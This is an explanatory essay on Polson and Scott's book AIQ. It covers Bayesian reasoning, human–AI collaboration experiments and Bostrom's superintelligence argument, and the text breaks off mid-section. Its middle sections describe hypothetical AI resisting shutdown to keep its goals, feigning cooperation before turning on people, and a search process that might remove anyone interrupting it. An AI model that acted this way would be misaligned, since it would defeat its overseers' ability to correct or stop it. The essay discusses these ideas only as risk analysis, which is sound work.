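# Nick Polson and James Scott on human–machine collaboration and the arguments for AI risk

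## What AIQ says about people and machines, and the cases it rests on

Nick Polson and James Scott are Bayesian statisticians, meaning they treat a probability as a degree of belief and revise it as evidence comes in. When they wrote *AIQ* (2018), a popular book on artificial intelligence (AI), Polson was a professor at the University of Chicago's business school and Scott taught statistics at the University of Texas at Austin. They argue, roughly, that AI is a set of statistical tools, that most of the ideas behind it are old, and that people who understand those ideas can use the tools to make better decisions. They think the fear that machines will rise against their makers, which they associate with the entrepreneur Elon Musk, comes mostly from films.

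The philosopher Nick Bostrom and others were much more worried. They had argued that a superintelligence, an intellect that greatly exceeds the best human minds in virtually all domains, could wipe out humanity without hating anyone. They consider this an existential risk, meaning a risk of human extinction or of permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects. Bostrom was writing about systems that might be built, since nobody had built a superintelligence by 2018. Polson and Scott wrote about the AI that existed then, which was domain-specific, meaning that each system performed well only on the kind of task its makers built or trained it for. People, by contrast, have general intelligence, the ability to learn and perform well across most kinds of task.

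*AIQ* came out in May 2018 with the subtitle *How People and Machines Are Smarter Together* in the United States. The British edition had a longer subtitle, which begins *How Artificial Intelligence Works* and ends with the hope of using that power to make the world better. The later American paperback also uses the British subtitle. The *Wall Street Journal*'s reviewer took the title as AI plus IQ, "the point being that we need both", in a passage that Homren (2018), in *AI, Newton and the Trial of the Pyx*, reprinted for a newsletter about coin books. The first American subtitle is the bolder of the two because it makes a measurable claim about results, but it leaves unclear whether people and machines together are smarter than just the person alone or also smarter than the machine alone.

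### AI as a chain of algorithms

Polson and Scott ask the reader to think of AI in terms of algorithms rather than droids. An algorithm is a set of step-by-step instructions explicit enough for a computer to follow, and on its own it does one narrow thing. Chaining many algorithms together produces AI, which Polson and Scott define as "a domain-specific illusion of intelligent behavior" in *The Robots Are Coming, and That's (Mostly) a Good Thing*, an excerpt from the book's introduction.

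Their example is asking Google Home, a voice assistant, where to find the best breakfast tacos in Austin. One algorithm turns the sound wave into a digital signal. Another turns the signal into phonemes, the units of sound in a language, and a third groups the phonemes into words. A search engine, itself a long chain of algorithms, looks for an answer, and two more algorithms put the answer into a sentence and speak it. Self-driving cars and fraud detectors work the same way, taking in data from one domain and producing a prediction or a decision.

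AI differs from ordinary software in two ways. Its output is usually a probability, so a fraud detector reports a 92% chance of fraud rather than a yes or no. It also learns the rule for spotting fraud from data. The programmer writes a learning procedure, which finds the patterns that distinguish fraudulent payments from honest ones in a large number of past examples.

*The Refugee*, the book's first chapter, has a worked case from Netflix. Suppose 100 subscribers have all seen both *Band of Brothers* and *Saving Private Ryan*. Seventy liked the first, and 56 of those 70 also liked the second. The conditional probability of liking the film, given that one liked the series, is therefore 56/70, or 80%, and the film is a sensible thing to recommend. Real subscribers have seen only a sliver of the catalogue, so the team that won Netflix's million-dollar prediction contest in 2009 used a model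 to fill the gaps:

Predicted rating = overall average + film offset + user offset + user–film interaction

The average film gets 3.7 stars. A popular film might get 0.4 more and a grumpy viewer might give 0.2 less, so the baseline for that viewer and film is 3.9. The interaction term captures what is particular to the pair, such as the viewer's taste for British murder mysteries. The algorithm infers these tastes from tens of millions of ratings, without anyone listing them beforehand.

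The word "illusion" matters to Polson and Scott. A phone that takes dictation will spell "weather" and "whether" correctly in the same sentence, but in a passage that Warwick quotes in a review, they insist that "There's no meaning involved", only probabilities for each word in its context. Their definition describes the AI of 2018 well. It is less useful as a guide to what AI might become, because a system with general intelligence would, by definition, not count as AI.

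### Why the user needs the statistics

If the output is a conditional probability, someone has to interpret it correctly, and people are bad at this. The usual mistake is to confuse the probability of A given B with the probability of B given A. Almost everyone who plays in the NBA practises basketball, but hardly anyone who practises basketball plays in the NBA. Nobody confuses the two probabilities in that example, but people do confuse them in medicine.

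The book's medical example is the screening mammogram, and illustrative figures are enough to show the point. Say that 1% of the women who come for screening have breast cancer, and that the test detects 80% of cancers and wrongly flags 10% of healthy women. A woman's scan comes back flagged. How likely is it that she has cancer? The tool for this is Bayes's rule, the formula for revising a probability when new evidence arrives:

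P(cancer | flagged) = P(flagged | cancer) × P(cancer) ÷ P(flagged)

The vertical bar means "given". The top of the fraction is 0.80 × 0.01 = 0.008. The bottom is the chance that a scan is flagged, rightly or wrongly, which is 0.008 + 0.10 × 0.99 = 0.107. Dividing gives about 7.5%. The reason for this result is easier to see with whole numbers of women.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
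| Cancer | 8 | 2 | 10 |
| No cancer | 99 | 891 | 990 |
| Total | 107 | 893 | 1,000 |

The test detects most of the women who have cancer. But there are so many more healthy women that false positives far outnumber true ones, and only eight of the 107 women who test positive have cancer, or about 7.5%. If a second, independent test of the same quality is also positive, a woman's probability of having cancer rises from 7.5% to about 39%.

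Doctors do poorly at this. According to teaching notes from UC San Diego, 95 out of 100 American doctors answered a mammogram question with about 75%. Researchers gave 24 German doctors another version, for which the right answer was about 9%. Eight said 10% or less, eight said 90%, and the other eight said between 50% and 80%.

This is the strongest part of Polson and Scott's argument. A machine that flags scans accurately does little good, and may do harm, if the doctor using it assumes that a flagged scan probably means cancer. They extend the point to politics and want courts, legislatures and voters to know enough of the technical basics to argue about AI from knowledge rather than fear. But knowing the statistics does not settle much here, because someone can be fluent in Bayes's rule and still be frightened of AI. Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the most prominent people warning of disaster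 from AI, teaches the same calculation in *When you are finished reading this, you will see Bayesian problems*, where 80 of 1,030 positive scans turn out to be cancer.

### The successes

Most of the evidence in *AIQ* consists of stories. Each of the seven chapters describes a historical figure who solved a problem with data, then shows how modern systems use the same idea.

The story that fits the American subtitle best has hardly any AI in it. In 1968 the USS *Scorpion*, a US Navy submarine, sank in the Atlantic, and the mathematicians who helped John Craven look for it used Bayesian search. The method begins with people. Experts say where they think the wreck might be, and their opinions give each square of the map a prior probability, meaning a probability before any searching. The ships then try a promising square. If they find nothing, its probability falls, though not to zero, since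 they may have missed the wreck, and every other square becomes a little more likely. For a square with probability *p*, where a search would find a wreck that was there with probability *q*, an empty search changes *p* to

*p*(1 − *q*) ÷ (1 − *pq*)

and divides the probability of every other square by (1 − *pq*). To take made-up numbers, a square at 40%, searched with a 75% chance of success, drops to 14%. A square at 30% goes up to 43% and is the next place to look. Self-driving cars use the same rule to work out where they are on the road, combining an estimate from their last known position with readings from a laser scanner.

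AIQ also tells the story of Makoto Koike, a Japanese car engineer whose mother spent eight hours a day sorting the family farm's cucumbers into nine classes by size, shape, colour and prickliness. Koike had no previous experience of AI, but he used TensorFlow, free software from Google, to build a machine that classified each cucumber from a photograph. The story is good evidence that amateurs could use these tools, but rather odd evidence that people and machines are smarter together, since the machine took over the judging and freed his mother's time.

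Kidney care is closer to what most readers would call collaboration. It is the main modern case in the chapter on Florence Nightingale. Scott presents her as a data scientist who persuaded hospitals to use statistics in *Florence Nightingale, Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Health Care*. Polson and Scott interviewed Katherine Heller and Mark Sendak, who worked on kidney care at Duke University. Using a computer to track the glomerular filtration rate, a measure of how fast the kidneys clean the blood, can give a doctor an early warning to act on.

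In another case, Russian agents used Facebook's advertising tools before the 2016 American election to aim divisive messages at narrow groups of voters. People were supposed to be watching but were not. In *The Refugee*, Polson and Scott call this the clearest example they know of why society cannot rely on machine intelligence without human supervision.

So "together" covers several arrangements: experts whose hunches are used in a calculation, doctors who act on a warning, regulators who monitor a system, and a farmer who no longer has to do the job. Success in one is weak evidence about the others. In particular, we can infer very little from the submarine search about whether a hospital's doctors will use a risk score well.

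### The failures

The last chapter is about what goes wrong. Google Flu Trends estimated the spread of influenza from people's Google searches, and its estimates drifted away from the official counts. Polson and Scott call this "model rust". The model learns the patterns of a particular period and doesn't adjust when people change how they search. The review in strategy+business' *Best Business Books 2018* (2018) lists model rust among the book's useful warnings for companies, along with the fact that an algorithm cannot detect when its own assumptions are wrong.

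Under the heading "bias in, bias out", *AIQ* discusses COMPAS, a tool that American courts use to score how likely a defendant is to commit another crime. The heading means that a model that learns from skewed records will reproduce the skew. As Downey explains, the news organisation ProPublica compared the tool's error rates for black and white defendants, and an article in the *Washington Post* answered that the tool's scores had the same predictive value for both groups. The tool could not have both equal error rates and equal predictive value.

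The reason is the same arithmetic as in the mammogram example. Imagine a test that catches 70% of the people who will reoffend and wrongly flags 30% of those who will not, with identical rates in two groups. If half of one group reoffends, a flag in that group is right 70% of the time. If 30% of the other group reoffends, a flag there is right only 50% of the time. As long as the groups reoffend at different rates and the test is imperfect, someone has to choose whether to give up equal error rates or equally reliable flags, and more data cannot settle that choice. This is a better argument for keeping people involved than the cucumber story provides.

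Polson and Scott move from COMPAS to human decisions, then return to science fiction. They complain in the introduction that critics who worry about biased algorithms forget how biased, and sometimes malicious, human decisions have always been.

### What chosen cases can show

One case is enough to prove that something is possible, but not to show how often it happens. Polson and Scott have good reason to know this, because their first chapter is about this problem.

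AIQ tells the story of Abraham Wald, a Hungarian-born statistician who advised the American military during the Second World War. The navy wanted to know where to put armour on aircraft, but had damage records only for the planes that came back. Polson and Scott illustrate the problem with invented damage figures for a real raid in August 1943, from which 60 of 376 bombers failed to return. Of the 316 survivors, 105 had holes in the fuselage, which makes the fuselage look like the most dangerous place to be hit. With estimates for the lost planes included, engine hits look more dangerous, because 105 of the 113 planes with fuselage hits got home (93%), compared with 29 of the 60 with engine hits (48%).

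Polson and Scott think there is little basis in fact for the popular internet story about Wald, in which the navy was about to armour the wrong part of its planes and he alone spotted the mistake, known as survivorship bias. In their account, everybody knew that the missing planes were the problem, and Wald did something much harder, which was to find a way to estimate what had happened to them.

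The book's success stories are a selected sample, like the returning planes that Wald studied. Koike's sorter reached its pages after a video of it became famous, and a sorter that bruised the cucumbers would have gone unnoticed. A hospital that buys a prediction system and quietly stops using it a year later does not usually get a chapter either. The chapter on failures partly addresses this problem, and many popular books on technology have nothing like it. But Flu Trends and COMPAS are also in the book because people had heard of them, and a few famous failures are not enough to estimate how often such systems fail. Applying Wald's method here would mean estimating the missing cases, using trials that count the disappointing results along with the good ones.

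### What the reviewers and the authors said

Reviewers mostly praised the book's explanations, which strategy+business called "impeccable". The publisher's page for *AIQ* quotes the *Sunday Times*, whose reviewer compared Polson and Scott to excitable mechanics under the bonnet of a sports car, and *New Scientist*, whose reviewer thought the book would help people sleep at night. The statistician David Spiegelhalter liked its frankness about the limits and risks of algorithms. The page also carries high praise from the economist Steven Levitt, who, according to the acknowledgements, introduced Polson and Scott to the literary agency that helped develop the book. Warwick gave it five stars out of five and remarked that it does not discuss how many jobs automation will eliminate.

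Polson and Scott both gave interviews in October 2018, and neither interview quite matched the book's American subtitle. Scott's came first, in Breaker's *James Scott Thinks Robots Will Help Us Stop Being So Dumb* (2018). Scott said machines had already taken over entirely in some areas, such as pricing, which shopkeepers used to do but which at Amazon now had "no human in the loop". Most decisions fell between full automation and none, with machines giving advice, and Scott expected this to matter first in health care. But Scott could not name an institution where doctors and machines worked together well at scale, or say who was building one. Scott was also scathing about IBM's advertisements for Watson, its question-answering system, and asked where the peer review was.

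That is a large concession, since much of the book's hope comes from medicine. Scott was optimistic because human judgment without algorithms is so poor. Midwives see mostly easy births and expect things to go well, while obstetricians see the emergencies and expect the worst, and an algorithm trained on all the births could correct both. A Texas judge Scott had lunch with never received a report on which of the defendants he considered dangerous went on to reoffend. These are good reasons to think that people could use the help, but they don't show that people improve when they get it, and Scott did not claim to know whether they do.

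In Chicago Booth's *New book recounts origins, mechanisms of artificial intelligence* (2018), Polson described a contest in which an algorithm beat 23 top radiologists "with ease" at judging whether images showed cancer. He said that people put in 10,000 hours of practice and computers put in 10 billion. When the interviewer remarked that there was no way to outpace that, Polson replied, "No, unfortunately not."

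Polson did not name the study or give its scores. As he described it, the study compared radiologists with the algorithm and did not test radiologists using it. If the algorithm does read scans much better than radiologists, a radiologist who overrules it will usually be wrong, and the two together will beat the algorithm alone only if the radiologist can tell which of its answers to distrust.

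## The book's case against fearing machines, compared with Bostrom's argument

Polson and Scott are calm about AI largely because an algorithm that beats 23 radiologists can still do only one job. They address the fear of rebellious machines in a few paragraphs of their introduction to *AIQ*, where they respond to Musk. The book's index lists Musk but not Bostrom or superintelligence.

Polson and Scott describe Musk as fearing that robots will become self-aware, decide they dislike human rule and start ruling people instead. Musk had called smart machines "our biggest existential threat" and compared building them to "summoning a demon". But he had also pointed people to a more careful argument. Shermer (2017) recounts in *Apocalypse A.I*, a sceptical column, that Musk told his Twitter followers in 2014 that Bostrom's new book, *Superintelligence*, was worth reading. The argument in *Superintelligence*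 doesn't involve robots resenting people. Polson and Scott answered the popular version of the fear, which is reasonable for a popular book but limits what their answer can show.

Polson and Scott make four points against fearing machines. First, people judge the danger by how easily examples come to mind (the availability heuristic), and the examples here are film villains such as the Terminator and HAL 9000. Second, nobody in 2018 had any idea how to build a robot with general intelligence. Alexa, for example, could read out a recipe for spaghetti Bolognese but could not chop the onions. Third, worrying about conquest by robots would be like de Havilland, which flew the first commercial jetliner in 1952, worrying about warp-speed travel to distant galaxies when it had real planes in the air. Fourth, if somebody's remote descendants do build a machine to terrorize people, "that will be their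 choice and their problem".

### Bostrom's argument step by step

Bostrom starts with the routes to superintelligence. In *Taking superintelligence seriously*, a review of Bostrom's book, Brundage (2015) lists faster emulations of human brains, genetic enhancement, links between brains and computers, and large networks of people and machines. Bostrom thinks AI is the most likely route, because people can copy software, edit it and give it more memory and processing power. He does not give a date. In *Nick Bostrom on artificial intelligence*, an Oxford University Press interview about his book, he said nobody knows when, and cited a survey in which the median expert gave a 50% chance of human-level machine intelligence by mid-century.

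Critics have attacked both the survey and the history behind this step. *Making AI Inevitable* (2025) suggests that the surveys may have over-represented people who already believed in a coming "Singularity", a sudden period of runaway technological growth. Wilks (2019), in *Danger Ahead With AI*, objects that Bostrom treats past growth in human intelligence as a step towards superintelligence, even though rising IQ scores may only be an artefact of the tests. The first criticism is a good reason to distrust the date, but the second barely weakens the case for the AI route, which doesn't depend on people getting cleverer.

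The next step is a possible rapid rise in ability. Bostrom puts it as a ratio:

Rate of improvement in intelligence = optimisation power ÷ recalcitrance

Optimisation power is the skilled effort that goes into improving the system, and recalcitrance is how hard the system is to improve. At first people supply the effort. If the system later does most of the research on itself, each improvement adds to the effort behind the next one. Suppose that effort grows in proportion to the system's intelligence, *I*, while recalcitrance stays the same. Then d*I*/d*t* = *cI*, where *c* is a constant, and intelligence grows exponentially. But if recalcitrance also grows in proportion to *I*, the two cancel out and intelligence grows linearly. The speed of progress therefore depends heavily on recalcitrance, which nobody knows how to measure.

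Brundage reports several doubts on this point. The economist Robin Hanson thinks intelligence is many separate mental skills, so there is no single place to improve it and no obvious way for one project to get far ahead of the rest of the world. The researcher Katja Grace found surprisingly little evidence that more funding for a technology strongly speeds up its progress. The AI scientist Yoshua Bengio suggested that growing complexity might become a barrier to progress, though he later became one of the best-known people warning about AI. A slow rise would give people more time to find mistakes, though it would not make superintelligence safe.

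Bostrom's next step is the orthogonality thesis, which he had already set out in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012). The thesis is that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal. By intelligence he means skill at prediction, planning and finding means to ends, so a system could excel at all of these and aim only to count the grains of sand on a beach. *Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) points out that this conflicts with Kantian traditions in ethics, in which a more rational being also understands morality better and is better able to act on it. Bostrom answers that even if a fully rational being would have to be moral, a machine could be very good at planning without being fully rational in that sense.

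That seems right, but the thesis is about which minds are possible and provides little evidence about which ones developers will build. Bostrom told Oxford University Press that most final goals would lead a capable enough machine to destroy humanity, which is a claim about possible goals. Developers do not choose goals at random, so the proportion of possible goals that are dangerous is not the probability of disaster.

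Bostrom uses instrumental convergence to explain why an odd goal might be dangerous. Some things are useful for almost any purpose, and he lists five: continuing to exist, keeping one's present goals, becoming more intelligent, improving one's technology and acquiring resources. A machine whose goal is to make paperclips has a reason to prevent people from switching it off, since that would mean fewer paperclips. Modest goals are not obviously safer. A machine that only had to make 32 paperclips might keep using resources to check that there were 32, as long as checking used up nothing that mattered to its goal. Bostrom allows exceptions, such as a machine that would have to give up too much to expand against equally powerful rivals.

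The last step is that a safe goal is hard to specify. A machine told to keep people safe and happy might "entomb everyone in concrete coffins on heroin drips", in an example from Bostrom's colleague Stuart Armstrong that Brundage quotes. Bostrom thought it more promising to give the machine a procedure than a list of values. The machine might, for example, work out what people would want if they thought about it long and hard, but nobody knew how to write that procedure down either. A mistake might also be permanent, since a machine has reasons to protect its existing goals. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) reports that people who expect extinction generally believe that once someone activates a superintelligence with the wrong goals, nobody will be able to change those goals or regain control.

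Bostrom's argument doesn't require machines to be self-aware or resentful. His definition of superintelligence, which *AI as IA* (2025) quotes, deliberately leaves open whether such a system would have conscious experience. He opens his 2012 paper by warning against attributing human motives to machines, and borrows an example from Yudkowsky that Polson and Scott could also have used. Old science-fiction magazine covers showed bug-eyed aliens carrying off women in torn dresses, and the artists had apparently not asked why a giant insect would find women attractive.

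### Would a tool be safe?

In *AIQ*, Polson and Scott compare a single algorithm to a power drill, which raises the question of why anybody would build a superintelligence that was more than a very good drill. One part of *Superintelligence* bears directly on this question.

In 2012 Holden Karnofsky, then a charity evaluator, argued for building AI as a tool rather than an agent, in a post that Grace (2014) quotes at length in *Superintelligence 16*. A tool such as Google Maps scores several routes and displays the best one, which the driver can ignore. An agent would work out the best action and then carry it out. Karnofsky thought programmers could nearly always separate these two steps, so a very capable AI could work out the best action and leave people to carry it out.

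Bostrom replies that ordinary software often fails to do what its programmers intended, and that these failures are survivable mainly because the software is weak, so it is a poor model for a safe superintelligence. He also thinks a modern economy has too many different and changing tasks for anyone to write a special-purpose program for each, so there will be strong demand for software with general intelligence. His most interesting reply is that if people give a program a test of success and let it look for anything that passes, a powerful search may find something they never intended. A person who follows the resulting plan can do just as much harm as a machine that carries it out.

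In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom describes researchers who used an evolutionary search program to design an oscillator, a circuit that produces a regular signal, without a capacitor, which engineers would normally consider essential. The winning design looked as if it should not work, but the tracks on the circuit board were acting as a radio aerial, picking up signals from nearby computers, which the circuit then amplified. He worries that a much stronger search might include plans for managing the search itself, such as getting more computing power or removing anyone who might interrupt it.

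Defenders of tool AI have answers to this. Grace distinguishes a program that looks for the plan that would produce the most paperclips from one that looks for the words to a user that would produce the most paperclips. Only the second program's goal favors persuading the user. A third kind of program predicts the consequences of a plan, and its designers select it for accuracy rather than for its effect on the world. Eric Drexler, a researcher at the Future of Humanity Institute, developed a related alternative in *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), where very capable AI consists of many services, such as translation, instead of one agent. His proposal is closer to the chains of algorithms in *AIQ* than anything in Bostrom is.

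One problem is that people have to understand the tool's output. *Tools versus agents* gives the example of asking a tool how to prevent human suffering and getting two plans, one to kill everybody and one to cure all diseases. The choice is easy if the tool describes both plans clearly, but much harder if the plans are long and technical and the tool writes the summaries. Another problem, which Grace raises, is that companies will be tempted to take people out of the process if people are slow and scarce compared with machines. Scott had already described pricing at Amazon as having no human in the loop.

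Bostrom shows that calling something a tool does not make it safe, but he does not show that a powerful tool would turn into an agent. The systems in *AIQ* are too narrow to be evidence either way.

### The four points against the argument

The point about film villains explains why people believe something, and a belief can have a bad cause and still be true. The authors' own subject makes this clearer. If films would frighten people about AI whether or not it was dangerous, then

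P(fear | danger) ≈ P(fear | no danger)

and, by Bayes's rule, learning that people are afraid should leave the probability of danger roughly where it was. It is not a reason to lower it. Polson and Scott are right that public alarm is poor evidence, but Bostrom doesn't rely on public alarm.

Bostrom also complains about films. He told Oxford University Press that "good-story bias" favours human heroes and a long struggle, whereas a more likely disaster is one in which nothing unusual happens until everybody is suddenly dead. The availability heuristic can also lead people to underestimate the risk, since nobody can remember an example of human extinction.

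Their second point, that nobody knew how to build general intelligence, was common ground. Bostrom said in 2014 that existing systems were mostly specialised. His claim is conditional, and it helps to separate the parts:

P(catastrophe) = P(someone builds superintelligence) × P(catastrophe | someone builds it)

Polson and Scott address the first factor, while orthogonality and the difficulty of specifying goals concern the second. If the first factor were tiny, they would be right to move on. But ignorance in 2018 does not show that it was tiny, and they go further than their evidence when they say in the introduction that machines will be smart only in their own domains "for the foreseeable future". They also say that nothing then available "even remotely foreordains" a robot with general intelligence, but a danger can be worth some attention without being foreordained.

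The de Havilland comparison is the most serious of the four, because attention and money are limited. It was a popular argument. Shermer reports that Andrew Ng, then at the Chinese technology company Baidu, had compared fear of AI to worrying about overpopulation on Mars. But warp-speed travel is an odd comparison for general intelligence, because no known physics gives engineers a way to achieve it, whereas every human brain shows that general intelligence is physically possible.

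Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, gave the best-known answer to "too early to worry" in his book *Human Compatible* (2019). He argued that when to start depends on both when the problem will arrive and how long the solution will take. If astronomers found an asteroid on course to hit the Earth in 2069, nobody would suggest waiting until 2068 to start work on a solution. Russell thought a better version of Ng's analogy would be a plan to move the human race to Mars without considering what people would breathe there.

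However, astronomers can calculate an asteroid's path, and they know roughly what they would be trying to deflect. AI safety work done before the systems exist may assume the wrong kind of system and be wasted. *Superintelligence* recommends considering agents whose values are cleanly separated from their beliefs, so that people could inspect the values. The large language models that came later lack this separation, so research that relied on it was of limited direct use to the people building them.

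Some waste in AI safety research is tolerable if the research is cheap. Brundage reports that Musk gave $10 million for it. Polson and Scott say technology companies were offering new PhDs $300,000, so Musk's gift would have paid about 33 of them for a year. Spending on that scale took very little away from policy on jobs or privacy. Russell's argument supports early work of this size better than it supports a crash programme.

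De Havilland's history supports both sides. Two of its Comet jetliners broke up in the air in 1954, and investigators traced the crashes to metal fatigue, a more urgent problem for the company than distant galaxies. But engineers made jets safe by studying the wreckage and changing the design, and Bostrom worries that a failed superintelligence would leave nobody to do that.

The fourth point assumes that harm needs a malicious builder, but in Bostrom's argument a kind and careful builder can still get the goal wrong. *AIQ*'s own account of Google Flu Trends supports this, since nobody designed the system to drift. Calling the danger "their problem" also dismisses it too quickly, because most of the people a dangerous machine might kill would have had no say in building it.

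### Both views in 2025

Among recent writers, the Princeton computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) come closest to *AIQ*'s position in their essay *AI as Normal Technology*. They mean "normal" in the way that electricity and the internet are normal, so they expect AI to have large effects, but over decades. Companies have to turn new methods into products, and then people and institutions have to learn to use them, which is especially slow where mistakes are dangerous.

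Unlike Polson and Scott, they address superintelligence directly, and they consider the usual idea of it incoherent. They distinguish a system's capability from its power, meaning what people allow it to affect, and want to limit that power with audits, monitoring and restricted permissions. They also doubt the paperclip story, because a system that took instructions absurdly literally would fail in minor jobs long before anyone trusted it with important ones.

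Bostrom had anticipated something like this in 2012. A machine might cooperate while cooperation served its goal, then abruptly turn to harming people when that served the goal better. Good conduct in minor jobs would then be weak evidence of good conduct in important ones. This is probably the main disagreement between the two sides, and neither can settle it by argument alone. *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, a reply from the forecasting group AI Futures Project, disputes six of the essay's theses, including slow adoption and the idea that controlling AI is enough without giving it the right goals. Another reply, *AI is Not Normal Technology*, suggests that the essay is popular mainly because people would like it to be true. This is the reverse of *AIQ*'s argument about film villains, and it is just as weak.

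Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue the opposite in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). They change Bostrom's last step, arguing that nobody can reliably give a modern AI any goal, even a well-chosen one, because developers train it rather than writing its goals. They want governments to enforce a global ban on advanced AI, the computing infrastructure behind it and research into better algorithms.

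Their near-certainty is hard to justify from an argument with this many steps. The engineer Alan Winfield, whom Shermer quotes, called the risk improbable because a long series of "ifs" would all have to come true. If there are five steps and each has a 90% chance of holding given the ones before, the conclusion has about a 59% chance. At 50% each, it has about a 3% chance. A 59% chance is well short of certainty, though even 3% is a high risk of everyone dying.

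### Bostrom's position in 2026

Bostrom still thinks the danger is real, but he now gives much more weight to the harm of delay. He ended *Superintelligence* (2014) by calling the reduction of existential risk humanity's principal moral priority, at least from an impersonal and secular perspective. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for a fatal condition, since about 170,000 people already die every day.

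The simplest calculation in the paper assumes that people now alive have 40 years left on average. If superintelligence cured ageing and kept everyone's risk of death at that of a healthy 20-year-old, they could expect about 1,400. Launching it with a probability *x* of killing everyone immediately would raise life expectancy if

(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40

which is true for any *x* below about 97%. The 1,400 years do nearly all the work. If superintelligence added only 20 years, the limit would be 33%. When Bostrom allows for safety improving over time, many versions of the model favour moving quickly to the capability and then pausing briefly before full deployment.

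The calculation counts only people who are already alive. In a preface to the online version, *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom says that an overall judgment would have to include other important factors. The paper also cites his 2003 finding that very long delays can be best if one also counts future generations and the delay reduces existential risk. In *Full speed ahead*, the mathematician Olle Häggström still reads the paper as mostly in favour of rushing, and he calls that position abhorrent in the present circumstances.

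## What experiments show about people and AI deciding together

Researchers have run hundreds of experiments on the claim in *AIQ*'s American subtitle, that people and machines are smarter together, though nobody can run one on superintelligence. Whether the claim holds depends on what they compare the pair with. Augmentation means that a person performs better with AI than without it. Synergy is harder to achieve because the pair must outperform both the person alone and the AI alone.

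If a hospital must have a doctor sign every report, augmentation is enough, because the hospital only needs AI to make the doctor better. A hospital that is free to choose should want synergy, because without it, either the doctor or the machine would be more accurate working alone.

### Why a pair can do worse than the machine

A pair can have augmentation without synergy. Suppose, for illustration, that a machine answers yes-or-no questions correctly 90% of the time, a person does so 75% of the time, and their errors are independent.

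| | Person right | Person wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machine right | 67.5% | 22.5% | 90% |
| Machine wrong | 7.5% | 2.5% | 10% |
| Total | 75% | 25% | 100% |

The person and the machine disagree in 30% of cases. Because there are only two possible answers, one of them is right each time they disagree, but the person is right in only a quarter of these disagreements, or 7.5% of all cases. If the person overrides the machine in a random half of the disagreements, the pair is right in the 67.5% of cases where both are right plus 15% where they disagree. The total is 82.5%, which is better than the person alone but worse than the machine alone.

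Each correct override gains a case and each mistaken one loses a case. If the person overrides the machine in a share *s* of all cases, and a share *c* of those overrides are correct, then

Accuracy of the pair = 90% + *s*(2*c* − 1)

The pair therefore beats the machine only if more than half the overrides are correct. A person who overrode the machine only when it was wrong would bring the pair up to 97.5%, so there is plenty to gain. But knowing when to override the machine is a different skill from answering the questions.

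A study of purchasing managers shows the same pattern. *People should use their judgment … except they're often lousy at it* (Collins 2018) quotes the management researchers Andrew McAfee and Erik Brynjolfsson describing it. The sociologist Chris Snijders used 5,200 computer purchases by Dutch companies to build a model that predicted which deals would come in on time and on budget and satisfy the buyer. The model's predictions were better than the managers'. Managers who saw them usually did better than their unaided colleagues but worse than the model. McAfee and Brynjolfsson advise companies to track how often people are right when they override a model, a record that the Texas judge Scott had lunch with did not have.

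### Two meta-analyses

A meta-analysis combines the results of many experiments. Since one experiment may count correct diagnoses and another may grade essays, researchers need a common unit, and the usual one here is Hedges' *g*. This is the difference between two groups' average results, measured in standard deviations and corrected for small samples:

*g* = (average of group 1 − average of group 2) ÷ standard deviation × small-sample correction

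The correction factor is slightly less than 1, because small samples tend to exaggerate differences. If doctors scored 70 alone and 75 with AI, and the standard deviation was 10, *g* would be about 0.5. If the scores followed a bell curve, the average doctor with AI would do better than about 69% of doctors without it.

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, pooled 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Every experiment measured the person alone, the AI alone and the two together. Most of the AI classified or predicted things rather than generating text or images. The same researchers covered generative AI in an update, *AutoAnalysis* (2026). AI agents searched for papers, read them and extracted the data, and the researchers checked samples of 30 papers at each stage.

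| | 2024 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Papers | 74 | 420 |
| Augmentation, *g* (95% interval) | 0.64 (0.53 to 0.74) | 0.53 (0.45 to 0.61) |
| Effect sizes for augmentation | 370 | 1,955 |
| Synergy, *g* (95% interval) | −0.23 (−0.39 to −0.07) | −0.35 (−0.52 to −0.18) |
| Effect sizes for synergy | 370 | 171 |

AI usually helped people, but the pair usually did worse than the better of the two alone. The two sets have few studies in common, so this result is unlikely to be specific to older technology. The results don't show that synergy is getting worse, because the two intervals overlap and the mix of tasks changed.

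The averages combine cases with very different results. In the 2024 analysis, the pair beat both partners when the person was better alone (*g* = 0.46) but did worse than the machine when the machine was better alone (*g* = −0.54). Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this with an experiment that used the same design for several tasks. In identifying birds, people alone were right 81% of the time, the AI alone 73%, and the two together 90%. In spotting fake hotel reviews, people alone were right 55% of the time, the AI alone 73%, and the two together 69%.

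People made the final decision in more than 95% of the systems in that analysis. The researchers suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at judging when to trust the machine, which would explain both results. If they are right, synergy becomes harder to achieve as AI improves, because people outperform the AI on fewer tasks. The 2026 results raise a similar problem. AI improved people's performance most where it was better than they were, and on those tasks the AI alone may do better still.

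Giving people and AI different parts of a task looks more promising. In the 2026 analysis, Vaccaro and colleagues found that this was associated with better results on both measures. This makes sense, because a person and a machine answering different questions have no disagreement to settle. Explanations from the AI were associated with greater augmentation, though the 2024 analysis had found no significant effect from them. All these 2026 findings are exploratory. The researchers tested many features without correcting for the number of tests, and experiments that divided the labour may have differed in other ways.

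The synergy result for generative AI also rests on limited evidence, since only 171 of the 1,955 effect sizes come with a test of the AI alone. The result still holds when outlying experiments are removed, at −0.20. The augmentation figure may be somewhat too high, because smaller experiments reported larger gains. The 2024 analysis left out tasks that neither partner could do alone, where one might expect collaboration to be most valuable. The search for the *Scorpion* was arguably such a task.

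### Radiologists and Bayes's rule

Polson and Scott also claim that people who understand the statistics will use the machines better. The most informative experiment on this tested how closely radiologists follow Bayes's rule when they see an AI's prediction.

Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026), in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, recruited 227 professional radiologists to read chest X-rays from past patients. They varied whether the radiologists also saw the AI's probabilities, the patient's clinical history, both or neither. They compared the radiologists' answers with the pooled opinion of five experienced chest specialists, because most of the conditions being assessed have no definitive test.

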